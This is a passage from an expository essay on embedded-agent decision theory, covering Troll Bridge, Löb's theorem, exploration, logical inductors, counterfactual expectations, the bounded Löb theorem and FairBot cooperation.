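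The argument also works with the original troll, which tests only whether PA is consistent. If the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0, then PA has proved that it doesn't cross. By the same steps as in the original proof, PA is then inconsistent, so the original troll blows up the bridge. A supporter could still call the probabilistic troll unfair because it punishes an agent when a particular line of code makes it cross. Using the original troll in step 5 avoids this objection, since the payoff again depends only on what the agent does and on whether PA is consistent.

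The claim that the agent is right about itself also still holds, since an agent with this code crosses only if PA is inconsistent. But we can no longer excuse its behavior by saying that it can't take risks.

### An agent that has not found the proof

Real agents don't know everything PA proves. One reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that an uncertain agent doesn't need a proof to cross, because a rule of thumb giving a 99% chance of safety would do. Demski replied that if an uncertain agent accepts the proofs it sees and eventually sees the proof that crossing leads to an explosion, its confidence in that result goes to 100%.

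Another reader asked what □ means for such an agent. If it means "PA proves", then step 3 fails, because the agent may not have seen the proof and its expectation for crossing may still be high. If it means "the agent has found a proof", then step 3 holds, but □ describes a search that finds only finitely many proofs, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Demski agreed that □ has to mean that the agent can find a proof. He pointed to bounded versions of Löb's theorem, but conceded that they need further assumptions, since a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof about itself. So the refusal is established for the idealised agent, but for a limited agent it depends on how the agent searches and how quickly it believes what it finds.

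### From the chicken rule to random exploration

An agent that faces the bridge many times might learn that it is safe, if it sometimes crosses at random to see what happens. But the troll punishes crossing for a dumb reason, and Demski counts random exploration as one. He supports this with a series of rules, each a small change from the one before:

- Take an action if you prove that you won't take it.
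- Take an action if you give it probability 0.
- Take an action if you give it a probability below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

The agent above gives probability 0 to exactly what PA refutes, so giving an action probability 0 is equivalent to proving that it won't take that action. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε also covers actions that the agent almost never takes and so knows little about. Choosing at random has the same effect, but uses an outside source of chance instead of the agent's own probabilities. Exploration ensures that the agent has experience of each action, whereas the chicken rule ensures that PA has models in which the agent takes each one.

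In each round, the exploring agent has a small chance of exploring, in which case it flips a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the previous agent's rules, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if it crosses and PA is inconsistent.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing in this round gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
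2. If it had compared the two actions, it would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. So it was exploring, or P(cross) = 0.
3. If it was exploring, the troll blows up the bridge.
4. If P(cross) = 0, PA is inconsistent. The agent knows that it sometimes explores, so probabilities that respect a consistent PA would give crossing some chance. The troll again blows up the bridge.
5. Either way the agent gets −10. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

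The agent now crosses only when it explores, and every such crossing ends in an explosion, so its experience agrees with the proof. If it explores in 2% of rounds, it crosses in 1% of all rounds and averages −0.1 per round. If it also crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would average 9.7.

### Why an ordinary learner is different

A typical reinforcement learner uses past rewards to estimate how good each action is, and does no logical reasoning. It doesn't need a chicken rule, but it must explore. If a troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses while exploring, the learner may never find out that a deliberate crossing is safe.

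Demski doesn't count this as a true Troll Bridge. A learner that starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing will cross deliberately in the early rounds, get 10 each time, and keep crossing. Whether it succeeds depends on its starting estimate, whereas an agent that respects proofs becomes certain, whatever its starting estimate, that the bridge will explode if it crosses.

One could make the troll stricter, so that it accepts a crossing only if the agent has a record of successful crossings to justify it. Every learner then fails, since none of them can make the first successful crossing. But the learner isn't reasoning badly when it avoids crossing, because crossing has hurt it every time. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds that in the original problem it seems the agent could just cross safely, while against the stricter troll the agent could do nothing.

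### Logical inductors

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences by running a market. Simulated traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a given sentence is true, and the price of a share serves as the sentence's probability. Traders whose bets pay off grow richer and have more influence on later prices. In round n, after the market has run for n steps, the simplest decision-maker built on a logical inductor takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, apart from occasional exploration.

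Demski claims in *Troll Bridge* that such an agent eventually refuses to cross. It may first cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, but it stops when it finds the Löbian proof. He omits the proof of this claim because the case is more complicated.

He had already published a sketch for a close relative of this agent. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, considers an agent that uses an early state of the inductor to choose how it will act in a later round. A safe crossing gives 10, the stream gives 5, and a crossing during exploration gives 0. The sketch, which he credits mainly to Eisenstat, runs as follows for a late enough round:

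1. Suppose the inductor has found a proof, by the stage at which the agent chooses, that crossing in this round gives 0.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. Then either it was exploring or crossing looked best.
3. By this stage, the inductor's probabilities nearly agree with the proof it has found, so the stream looked best.
4. So the agent was exploring, and it gets 0.
5. The inductor's having found the proof therefore implies that the proof's conclusion is true. By a version of Löb's theorem, the inductor finds such a proof.

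Demski said that he had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano commented that he didn't believe the argument, and suggested testing it on an inductor where one trader starts with 90% of the money and trades to make the agent cross. If that trader can keep the price of "crossing is safe" high, step 3 may fail, because the agent could cross after the inductor had found the proof.

Demski answered that it depends on how the inductor treats proofs. If a sentence's probability jumps to 100% as soon as the inductor proves it, the proof immediately removes the rich trader's influence. Other inductors come to believe proved sentences quickly but not immediately. He would be surprised if the two kinds behaved very differently, but he could see how the delay might block the argument.

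### An inductor that may get across

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) follows up this exchange, using payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for the stream. It concludes that an inductor whose probability for a statement jumps to 100% when the statement is proved probably does end up refusing to cross.

The standard inductor may also fail, because of a loophole in how it limits its traders. Each trader has a budget, and the market scales down any bet that could lose more than that budget in some world compatible with what the inductor has proved. A proved sentence is true in all of those worlds, so buying shares in it can't lose money, and the market doesn't limit the purchase. A trader with very little money can wait for the proof and then buy as many shares as it can specify, outweighing the rich trader's bets in favor of crossing. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore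 change the price, and with it the agent's choice, which is what the Löbian argument requires.

The post's repair also limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day. It adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that buys shares that pay out if a crossing succeeds. The enforcer buys whenever the price is below 51 cents and spends all its remaining money if the price falls to 50.5 cents. Buyers get their money back if the agent doesn't cross. As long as the enforcer has money left, the agent expects more than 0.5 from crossing, so it crosses.

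The enforcer should also make a profit. It pays at most 51 cents for a share that is worth a dollar after a deliberate crossing and nothing after an exploratory one, and most crossings are deliberate, so traders who bet against it lose on average. To show that these traders never become rich enough to beat it, the post relies on the conjecture that a gambler in a losing game is very unlikely ever to catch up with an opponent who started with a large enough lead. The post also assumes that news of safe and unsafe crossings arrives without bias.

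The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, since some traders can exploit it by betting ever larger amounts on settled sentences. The post argues that the market keeps all the good properties proved for the original, but calls the solution "horribly hacky". So whether an inductor crosses depends on technical details of the market. Neither the sketch of failure nor the successful construction is a complete proof.

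### A rich trader can also keep the agent from learning

An agent built on an inductor can fail without any troll or Löbian proof, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows with the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to bet that taking the ten would give very little, through conditional contracts that are void if the agent doesn't take the ten. The trader also bets, correctly, that taking the five gives 5.

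The agent expects a low payoff from the ten, so it takes the five. The bets about the five come out right and the bets about the ten are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The obstacle is that an agent never observes the outcome of an action it doesn't take, so no evidence corrects its beliefs about that action.

A commenter suggested adding other traders to ensure that the market gives every action some minimum probability. Another replied that the rich trader still wouldn't lose any money, because the contracts don't pay out unless the agent actually takes the ten sometimes. Exploration makes the agent do so, and the exploring agent learns to take the ten in all but a small fraction of rounds.

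But exploring can mean taking a terrible action, which may be disastrous even if it happens rarely. The larger problem is that an action taken while exploring can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, for example because a predictor expects one and not the other.

Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus a bonus of $100 times the probability its inductor assigned to it taking the five. If it takes the five 99% of the time, it usually gets $99 + $5 = $104. When it explores and takes the ten, it gets $99 + $10 = $109, because the prediction was already made. It learns that the ten is better and switches. Once it takes the ten 99% of the time, it usually gets $1 + $10 = $11. The agent correctly learned that taking the ten earns more when it explores, but it applied this to its deliberate choices. The exploring agent at Troll Bridge has an extreme form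 of the same problem, since its exploratory crossings always end in an explosion, though deliberate ones never would.

The inductor could instead give probability 1 to everything it has proved. According to a reply to *Two Major Obstacles*, this solves the five-and-ten problem if the inductor also respects the basic laws of logic, because the proof that taking the ten gives 10 overrides the rich trader. *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that the loophole in the standard inductor already has this effect, so the rich trader isn't guaranteed to keep control there either. It also conjectures that choosing the order in which proofs arrive could make any given inductor settle on either the five or the ten.

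These repairs conflict because responding quickly to proofs protects the agent from a rich trader in the five-and-ten problem but also lets the Löbian proof stop it from crossing the bridge.

### Why probability helps with trust

Uncertainty does seem to get around Löb's theorem in a different problem, where an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor needs some reason to trust what the later agent will do. If both reason in PA, the earlier agent would like to prove that whatever its successor proves safe is safe. This has the form □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it only when it already proves φ. The earlier agent can therefore trust only conclusions it could have reached itself.

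In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that this obstacle doesn't necessarily apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They credit this point to Stuart Armstrong, who pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain updateless agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. In the most interesting result, the agent knows that it will follow the same decision rule later but doesn't know what it will do.

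The assumptions are strong. The agent must be able to estimate how good its later choice will be about as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also assume a fair environment that doesn't punish agents for how they think, which excludes a troll that targets exploration. They hope to extend the results to agents based on logical induction, but have only conjectures about how.

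Probability helps with trust because an agent that can't prove □φ → φ can still rely on it if it assigns it a high probability. At Troll Bridge, PA does prove □φ → φ, by following the agent's code. PA therefore proves φ by Löb's theorem, whatever probabilities the agent uses, and the agent accepts φ because PA has proved it.

An agent can therefore cross only if it gives a proof less than full weight, as the market with the enforcer does. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* says that some looseness of this kind can block the Troll Bridge argument, but describes it as worryingly unprincipled. If an agent crosses only because its beliefs follow logic loosely, making its beliefs more accurate could make its decisions much worse.

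## The view that consequences must be learned, or reasoning limited

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for a way for the agent to cross the bridge while its beliefs follow logic strictly, so that a proved sentence gets probability 1. The agent would learn the numbers it uses to compare actions from experience, and a proof wouldn't automatically change them. He first has to deal with an argument of his own that seems to rule this out.

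### Betting against an agent with two sets of expectations

EDT chooses by conditional expectations. Causal decision theory, in the broad sense Demski uses here, chooses by counterfactual expectations, meaning what the agent thinks each action would bring about. Demski claims he can make a Dutch book against any agent whose conditional and counterfactual expectations differ. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss.

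Suppose an agent believes only a faulty reasoner would cross the bridge, so it thinks the bridge has a 5% chance of holding given that the agent crosses. When it considers what crossing would cause, it puts the chance at 95%. A bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if the bridge holds.

1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to buy a ticket from it for 10 cents. The deal is void if the agent doesn't cross. Given that it crosses, the agent expects to pay out 5 cents on average, so it accepts.
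2. When the agent is about to choose, the bookmaker gives it an extra option, which is to cross and buy a ticket for 90 cents. The agent judges its options by counterfactual expectations, so the ticket looks worth 95 cents, and it prefers this to crossing without a ticket.
3. If the agent crosses, the two tickets cancel out and it has lost 80 cents, whether or not the bridge holds. If it doesn't cross, no money changes hands.

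If the agent assigns crossing a nonzero probability beforehand, a small side bet on whether it will cross can make it lose in either case. An agent that foresaw the second offer could refuse the first, but it would then be protecting itself against its own later choice.

Demski concludes that the two kinds of expectation should be equal. Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, eventually agreed with Demski about the Dutch book. Some of Demski's readers were less impressed, and one asked why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer. Demski granted that this was a weakness and said he trusts Dutch-book arguments largely because they have led to properties that are appealing for other reasons.

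### Expectations that differ only inside a supposition

Equal expectations seem to lead back to EDT, which refuses to cross. Demski blames this refusal on the idea that we should reason about an action by adding it to what we know and seeing what follows. If the agent has proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up" and then adds "I cross", it can infer the explosion in one valid step.

Eisenstat had treated counterfactual expectations as subjective, much as Bayesians treat prior probabilities. One then has to find only the rules that make these expectations coherent, not the objectively correct expectations. One such rule is that if an agent believes B would happen if it did A, and it does A, then B happens. An agent bound only by this rule can cross the bridge, because its counterfactual expectations don't have to follow every proof. But it can also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and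 it is open to the Dutch book.

Demski's compromise is that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation the agent actually gets into, but may differ in a situation that somebody supposes in the course of a proof. He gives the example of an agent whose counterfactual expectation is 10 for crossing and 0 for the stream. The Löbian argument now goes wrong:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
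2. The agent's beliefs respect proofs, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10.
3. Its counterfactual expectation is still 10, so it crosses.
4. It crosses because crossing looks best, and not because of a chicken rule. The troll therefore leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10.

Löb's theorem would apply only if PA could prove at this point that crossing gives −10, and it can't. So the argument produces no proof that crossing is bad, and the conditional expectation can also be 10. The disagreement between steps 2 and 3 exists only under the supposition in step 1, where no bookmaker can profit from it.

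The original troll, which tests whether PA is consistent, needs a small adjustment. This agent crosses regardless of what PA proves, so its crossing is not evidence about whether PA is consistent. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent, its conditional expectation for crossing is 9.8, and its counterfactual expectation should be the same.

Demski also considered a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. He dismissed it because it would punish every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does. EDT doesn't cross, so no agent could cross safely and there would be no dilemma.

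### A sequence of crossings

A programmer who writes the number 10 into the agent has solved the problem for it. One reader objected that this ignores the information in the problem and puts the desired answer into the agent's starting beliefs. Demski answers that the agent should learn the number from what happens when it crosses. It should experiment only when the information seems worth the risk, rather than at random, which can be disastrous.

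Suppose an agent expects to meet the same bridge hundreds of times, with a troll that tests only PA's consistency. It initially guesses that crossing gives −2. For simplicity, let its counterfactual expectation be an average that counts this guess as four past crossings and each real crossing as one. The stream always gives 0.

| Real crossings so far | Expected payoff of crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
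| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 9.1 |

On the first day, the stream looks better. But the agent crosses as an experiment, because it isn't sure of its guess and could gain on hundreds of later days if crossing turns out well. It gets 10, and the average rises to 0.4. From then on it would cross even without any interest in learning, and the average climbs towards 10.

Suppose that after 50 crossings PA proves that the next one will give −10. The average depends only on past results, so it stays at 9.1 and the agent crosses. The bridge holds, which means PA has proved something false. Since PA is sound, there is no such proof. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent based on a logical inductor would refuse to cross because of the Löbian proof, even after 50 good crossings.

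Demski expects the counterfactual and conditional expectations to converge, because if they kept disagreeing about crossing, the agent would have a reason to keep testing it. For this to happen, the agent must care enough about the future and not be afraid of traps, which are actions that do irreparable harm. An agent that thinks the explosion might kill it may never make the first crossing.

### Learning about the action not taken

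Demski found that the lack of feedback on untaken actions can also disrupt learning in a repeated Newcomb's problem. In his version the predictor is perfect, the small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's expectations come from a market in which two groups of traders bet on what each choice would give.

The physical traders hold the contents of the big box fixed. When the agent is equally likely to make either choice, they expect $5 from taking one box and $6 from taking both. The logical traders expect $10 from taking one box and $1 from taking both. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10. The physical traders conclude that the big box was full, so taking both would have given $11. If they have most of the money, the price for taking both boxes moves to $11, and the logical traders who bet on $1 lose their stakes, even though the agent would never get more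 than $1 by taking both.

Demski had not proved that the physical traders keep control forever. A reader suggested that the price for the choice not made might stay where it was, in which case the logical traders could win. Demski replied that this would be great if it were right.

One possible fix is a contract that refunds every bet on an action the agent doesn't take. The logical traders would then lose nothing when the agent takes one box, and the physical traders would lose money whenever it takes both and gets only $1.

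Ordinary conditional bets already give refunds, but their prices also respond to proofs. A trader builds a bet on "the bridge holds, given that the agent crosses" by combining a bet that the agent crosses and the bridge holds with a hedge that pays if the agent doesn't cross. If PA proves that crossing causes an explosion, the first bet becomes worthless and the conditional price falls to 0. In Demski's contract, the bet and the hedge are inseparable, so a trader who bets on the explosion profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up.

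To use this contract, the agent has to give up the standard formula for conditional probability, in which the probability of B given A is the probability of A and B divided by the probability of A. Philosophers have questioned the formula for conditions with probability 0, but Demski would also depart from it where it is well defined. He admits that his contract "sounds like a huge hack".

### The charge of ignoring evidence

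A reader of *Troll Bridge* complained that this kind of agent ignores conclusive evidence. If it has proved that crossing gives −10 and still acts on an expectation of 10, it has proved its own expectation wrong. The reader wondered how anyone could trust its expectations in other situations.

Demski replied that he is making exactly this sacrifice, and that any agent whose expectations fully follow what is provable will fail at Troll Bridge. He also denied that the proof is evidence in the relevant sense. As in the five-and-ten problem, a proof can be valid merely because the agent doesn't take the action, in which case it doesn't show what the action would have led to. When the agent does cross, it can observe the result, and its expectation has to match. In any case, an agent that works as he describes never encounters such a proof.

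This reply works for Troll Bridge. The agent crosses, so a proof that crossing gives −10 would be about an action it actually takes. Its conclusion would have to be true, so no such proof can exist if the bridge holds.

Learning consequences only from experience causes trouble even in ordinary problems. Suppose the universe's code contains a line that returns −1,000 if the agent presses a red button. A proof that pressing the button is bad takes one or two steps, and the agent should obviously act on it. An agent that learned only from results would have to press the button to find out. Demski hopes that the agent will learn that proofs are usually good predictions, and will make an exception only where experience keeps contradicting them. But the agent needs proofs most when it considers an action it has never taken, and he doesn't say how it would decide which proofs to trust then.

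Another reader argued that a new troll could defeat the proposal. Suppose the agent's counterfactual reasoning follows some system X instead of PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X supports the kind of reasoning PA does, the original argument also works for X, and the agent doesn't cross. Demski called this a serious concern. He plans to keep the rules for counterfactuals too weak to support the argument. But he accepted that a learner with the wrong starting beliefs could come to rely on PA-like reasoning and fail again, and he had no way to rule out such beliefs as irrational.

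The proposal has no formal guarantee. Demski calls the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" if the mathematics works out, but says in the same post that he hasn't constructed a concrete solution.

### Bounded inductive agents

There is a guarantee for a different kind of learner. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also consults a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

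- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall from its promises grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis starts with no money, gets a small allowance each round, and can't bid more than it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward.

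They prove that if some option yields a reward of at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and simple programs can identify the option and the amount, then the agent's average reward is eventually at least that amount. Repeated versions of the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge satisfy these conditions, though the theorem isn't specifically about them.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the five is worth 0.5, the ten is worth 1, and there are only two hypotheses. The first recommends the five and promises 0.5, and the second recommends the ten and promises 1. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowances, the second hypothesis gets 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/12 in the third, and so on. Within five rounds it has about 0.52, enough to outbid the first hypothesis. It pays 0.52, the agent takes the ten, and the hypothesis receives 1. It can now bid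 1 in every round and get it back, so the agent keeps taking the ten.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a rich trader that keeps an agent away from the ten by betting that taking it would pay badly. The auction avoids this difficulty because a hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends, so it can't block another option by predicting a bad outcome.

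In the Troll Bridge problem, suppose an explosion is worth 0, taking the stream is worth 0.5 and crossing the bridge safely is worth 1. If the troll tests only whether PA is consistent, every bridge crossing is worth 1, so the agent eventually crosses the bridge in nearly every round. If the troll also blows up some crossings because of how the agent chose them, the theorem guarantees only the 0.5 from the stream.

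The theorem concerns average rewards over an endless series, so it can't guide a decision about a single bridge. The theory also doesn't define a reward for an option the agent didn't take. The result shows that a learner can cross without determining what would have happened otherwise, and so without finding a mistake in the Löbian argument.

Demski has a similar reservation about infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which the agent assumes only that the world satisfies certain constraints and prepares for the worst case they allow. He finds it plausible that such an agent would handle Troll Bridge by discarding hypotheses that do badly there, but thinks this wouldn't show what the correct reasoning is. A researcher who works on the approach suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what the result would be. The 2025 proof sketches by Demski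 and colleagues for updateless agents don't settle either problem.

### Stopping before the proof

Another approach keeps EDT's way of evaluating actions but tries to exclude the harmful proof from the calculation. A reader of *Troll Bridge* described how a person could cross by reasoning that they are generally sensible, concluding that crossing will probably go well, and then no longer thinking about it. An agent could do the same if it had an action, "stop thinking about this", and regularly considered whether to take it.

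The reader added that this might invalidate the Löbian argument, in which one infers from the agent's crossing that something went wrong with its logic. An agent that tends to avoid dangerous lines of thought may instead have crossed because it avoided this one.

Demski asked how the agent would decide to stop reasoning. If it stops because it has seen the proof, it is too late. The proof is only a few lines long, so the agent may find it before it first considers stopping. It could stop earlier, but a reasoner's first beliefs, including those about which thoughts are harmful, are usually poor and need time to become sensible. An agent that wrongly stops has no way to discover the mistake.

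### Rolling back after the proof

The same reader suggested letting the agent undo its reasoning. When it finds the harmful proof, it restores its earlier beliefs, forbids that line of reasoning, and tries another. If it did this with all bad news, it would believe only what it liked, so the reader proposed that the agent use its ordinary decision procedure to choose a rule for when to roll back. A rule such as "forget any Troll Bridge proof" might do well, while "forget anything disappointing" would clearly do badly.

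Demski first objects that if an agent restores its old state exactly, it will repeat the same reasoning and find the proof again. The restored state must therefore contain some mark of what happened. But then the agent isn't really ignorant, because it may work out from the forbidden path what it must have found there.

Demski shows that even perfect forgetting can fail. In the example, a predictor acts only if the agent comes to understand the predictor's scheme, in which case the predictor rewards one action and punishes every other.

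- If the agent never understands the scheme, the predictor leaves it alone.
- If it understands the scheme and acts on it, it gets the reward.
- If it understands the scheme and then forgets it, it no longer knows which action to take, and the predictor will probably punish it.

The third agent has the same beliefs as the first, but it is worse off because the predictor responds to what it once understood.

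### Choosing a policy early

An agent can also choose a policy early in its reasoning and keep to it whatever it proves later. Besides Troll Bridge, a good reason to do this comes from a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can work out the prediction before choosing. It then treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, and a predictor that expects this leaves the big box empty. An agent that committed to one box before working anything out would get the million dollars in the big box.

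It is hard to decide how early the agent must choose. If it always chooses at the same early stage, its beliefs never improve. In Demski's 2017 version, it chooses at later stages as the rounds go by, so its beliefs do improve. But eventually the stage is late enough to include the Löbian proof, and then, according to the sketch that Christiano doubted, the agent stops crossing.

Demski regards stopping and rolling back as attempts to get the benefits of choosing early without knowing how much reasoning to allow, a problem he considers hard and unsolved. He also pointed out that both produce expectations that don't follow everything the agent could prove, which the reader had criticised in Demski's proposal. The reader considers the proof real evidence and has to keep the agent from using it, but Demski thinks it isn't evidence about crossing, so the agent can keep reasoning and still cross.

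## Finite proof searches and programs that cooperate

Any agent that could actually run can search only finitely many proofs. This limit might already protect it from the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, because both used Löb's theorem, which is about everything PA can prove, with no limit on proof length.

Suppose an agent searches all proofs of up to 1,000 characters. It may find a 600-character proof of φ → ψ and a 600-character proof of φ but fail to prove ψ, because joining the two gives a proof of about 1,200 characters. The statements the agent can prove are therefore not closed under deduction. The usual proof of Löb's theorem joins proofs in this way several times, so it fails for a limited search. Demski replied to this objection by pointing to bounded versions of the theorem.

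### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "the agent that searches proofs of up to k characters takes the five".

**Bounded Löb's theorem** applies when PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. In that case, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

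The theorem makes three assumptions about how PA is written down. First, proofs may introduce abbreviations. Second, writing a number k takes about lg k symbols, where lg k is roughly the number of binary digits in k. Third, if φ has a proof of n characters, then PA can prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists, and PA can prove this fact about itself. The limit f(k) must also grow faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of lg k.

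The proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a limit g(k) that grows faster than lg k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k).

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. Then PA can prove that it does in at most E(g(k)) characters.
3. Joining these proofs with line 1 gives a proof of p(k). For large k, this proof is shorter than f(k) characters, so p(k) is true by the theorem's hypothesis.
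4. Lines 2 and 3 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). By line 1, this is ψ(k) itself.
5. Lines 1 to 4 are a single proof that covers every large k. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, we only need to write in the number, which takes a multiple of lg k characters. For large k this fits within g(k).
6. So ψ(k) has a short enough proof, and by line 4, p(k) is true.

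The general proof has a fixed length, while the limit keeps growing, so the extra characters eventually fit. "For large enough k" means that k is past the threshold where they do. This threshold depends on the statement and the proof system, and the theorem doesn't specify its value or what the agent does below it.

Critch expected E(n) to grow only in proportion to n in practical theorem provers. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) assumed this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* instead proves a bound for one specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". The bound is a polynomial of degree 16, and the paper does not use abbreviations. A polynomial is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose length is some power of lg k.

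The weaker bound could still make the threshold very high. If E(n) were exactly n¹⁶ and the relevant proofs had lg k characters, E(lg k) would stay above k until k had about 33 digits. This is only an illustration, since checking a proof may take far less work than the bound allows.

The paper's proofs are in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The bound on E accounts for 96,000 of about 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of the code, but the results don't depend on trusting them.

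### The five-and-ten problem with a limited search

Suppose Demski and Garrabrant's agent checks every proof of up to k characters. Let P(k) be the sentence "taking the five gives 5 and taking the ten gives 0" for this agent. If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the agent finds it and takes the five, which makes P(k) true. PA can prove from the agent's code that this holds for every k. So the bounded theorem applies with f(k) = k, and P(k) is true for every k above the threshold.

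As before, P(k) is true only if the agent takes the five, so the agent takes the five whenever its limit is high enough. An agent with a very low limit finds no such proof and takes the ten, so more reasoning makes the result worse.

This answers the objection about deduction only for agents that finish their search before acting. If an agent stops at the first proof that compares the two bills, its choice still depends on the search order, as Benson-Tilsen showed.

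### Troll Bridge with a limited search

The original troll tests whether PA proves a contradiction, with no limit on the length of the proof. A limited agent refuses to cross this troll's bridge, and we can show this without the bounded theorem.

1. Suppose the agent crosses. Its search is finite, so PA can prove that it crosses by following the run, however long that takes.
2. The agent crossed because it found a proof that crossing gives 10, or a proof that crossing gives 0.
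3. If it proved that crossing gives 10, then PA proves that the agent crosses and the bridge holds, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA is inconsistent.
4. If it proved that crossing gives 0, then PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, because the troll's code never pays 0 for crossing. With line 1, PA is again inconsistent.
5. Either way, the bridge blows up.

PA can carry out this argument for every limit k at once, which is essentially why Eisenstat's counterexample also held when the proof search was limited.

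But nobody could build this troll, because it would have to search infinitely many proofs. A buildable troll would look only for proofs of a contradiction that are up to m characters long. For each m, PA can prove that there are none, because only finitely many proofs need checking. If the agent's limit k is large enough for that proof and a few more lines, the agent proves that crossing gives 10 and gets across. This is like the case where the agent reasons in PA+1 while the troll tests PA, except that the agent has a longer search instead of a stronger theory.

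A result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, cited in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion*, sets a minimum length for the agent's search. A proof ruling out contradictions of up to m characters needs at least m^ε characters, for some fixed ε above 0. The result also suggests how a troll could still win. Suppose the agent found a proof that crossing gives 10. PA could then prove that the agent crosses by checking that proof, which takes about E(k) characters, and conclude that there is no contradiction of up to m characters. If m is large enough that m^ε exceeds the length of this whole argument, the argument cannot exist, so the agent finds no such proof and stays off the bridge. When E is a polynomial, the troll's designer can read k from the agent's code and choose a suitable m that is also polynomial in k.

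This outline shows that the agent doesn't cross, but not that it can find a proof that crossing is bad. Showing that would require going through the Löbian proof of Troll Bridge and counting characters. The difficult part is where PA proves that the agent won't cross, then that crossing gives 10, and then that the agent's first test succeeds. If the search is limited to proofs of at most k characters, the proof that crossing gives 10 may be a few characters too long, in which case the first test doesn't find it.

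Critch and colleagues deal with a similar problem by assuming a proof of at most k/2 characters, which leaves room for the extra lines. That doesn't work here, because the proof that made the agent cross may already use all k characters. Neither Critch's papers nor the 2026 formalization works through Troll Bridge. The bounded theorem therefore settles five-and-ten, but the result for a troll that someone could build depends on how the two limits compare.

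### FairBot

The same kind of proof can also make agents do better. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma and each can read the other's source code before choosing. The payoffs are the same as before, so each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. But two such programs defect against each other if they differ by so much as a comment in the code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program that doesn't need an exact match:

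```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot": return C
    return D
```

No opponent can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is sound.

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Slepnev. One might expect both searches to fail, since each program seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the outcome wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it. To see that the two programs needn't be identical, let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

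1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B. By line 1, both programs then cooperate.
3. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The programs can be in different languages and use different theories. A FairBot that reasons in PA plus the false axiom □⊥ still cooperates with one that reasons in PA+1, since both can prove everything PA proves.

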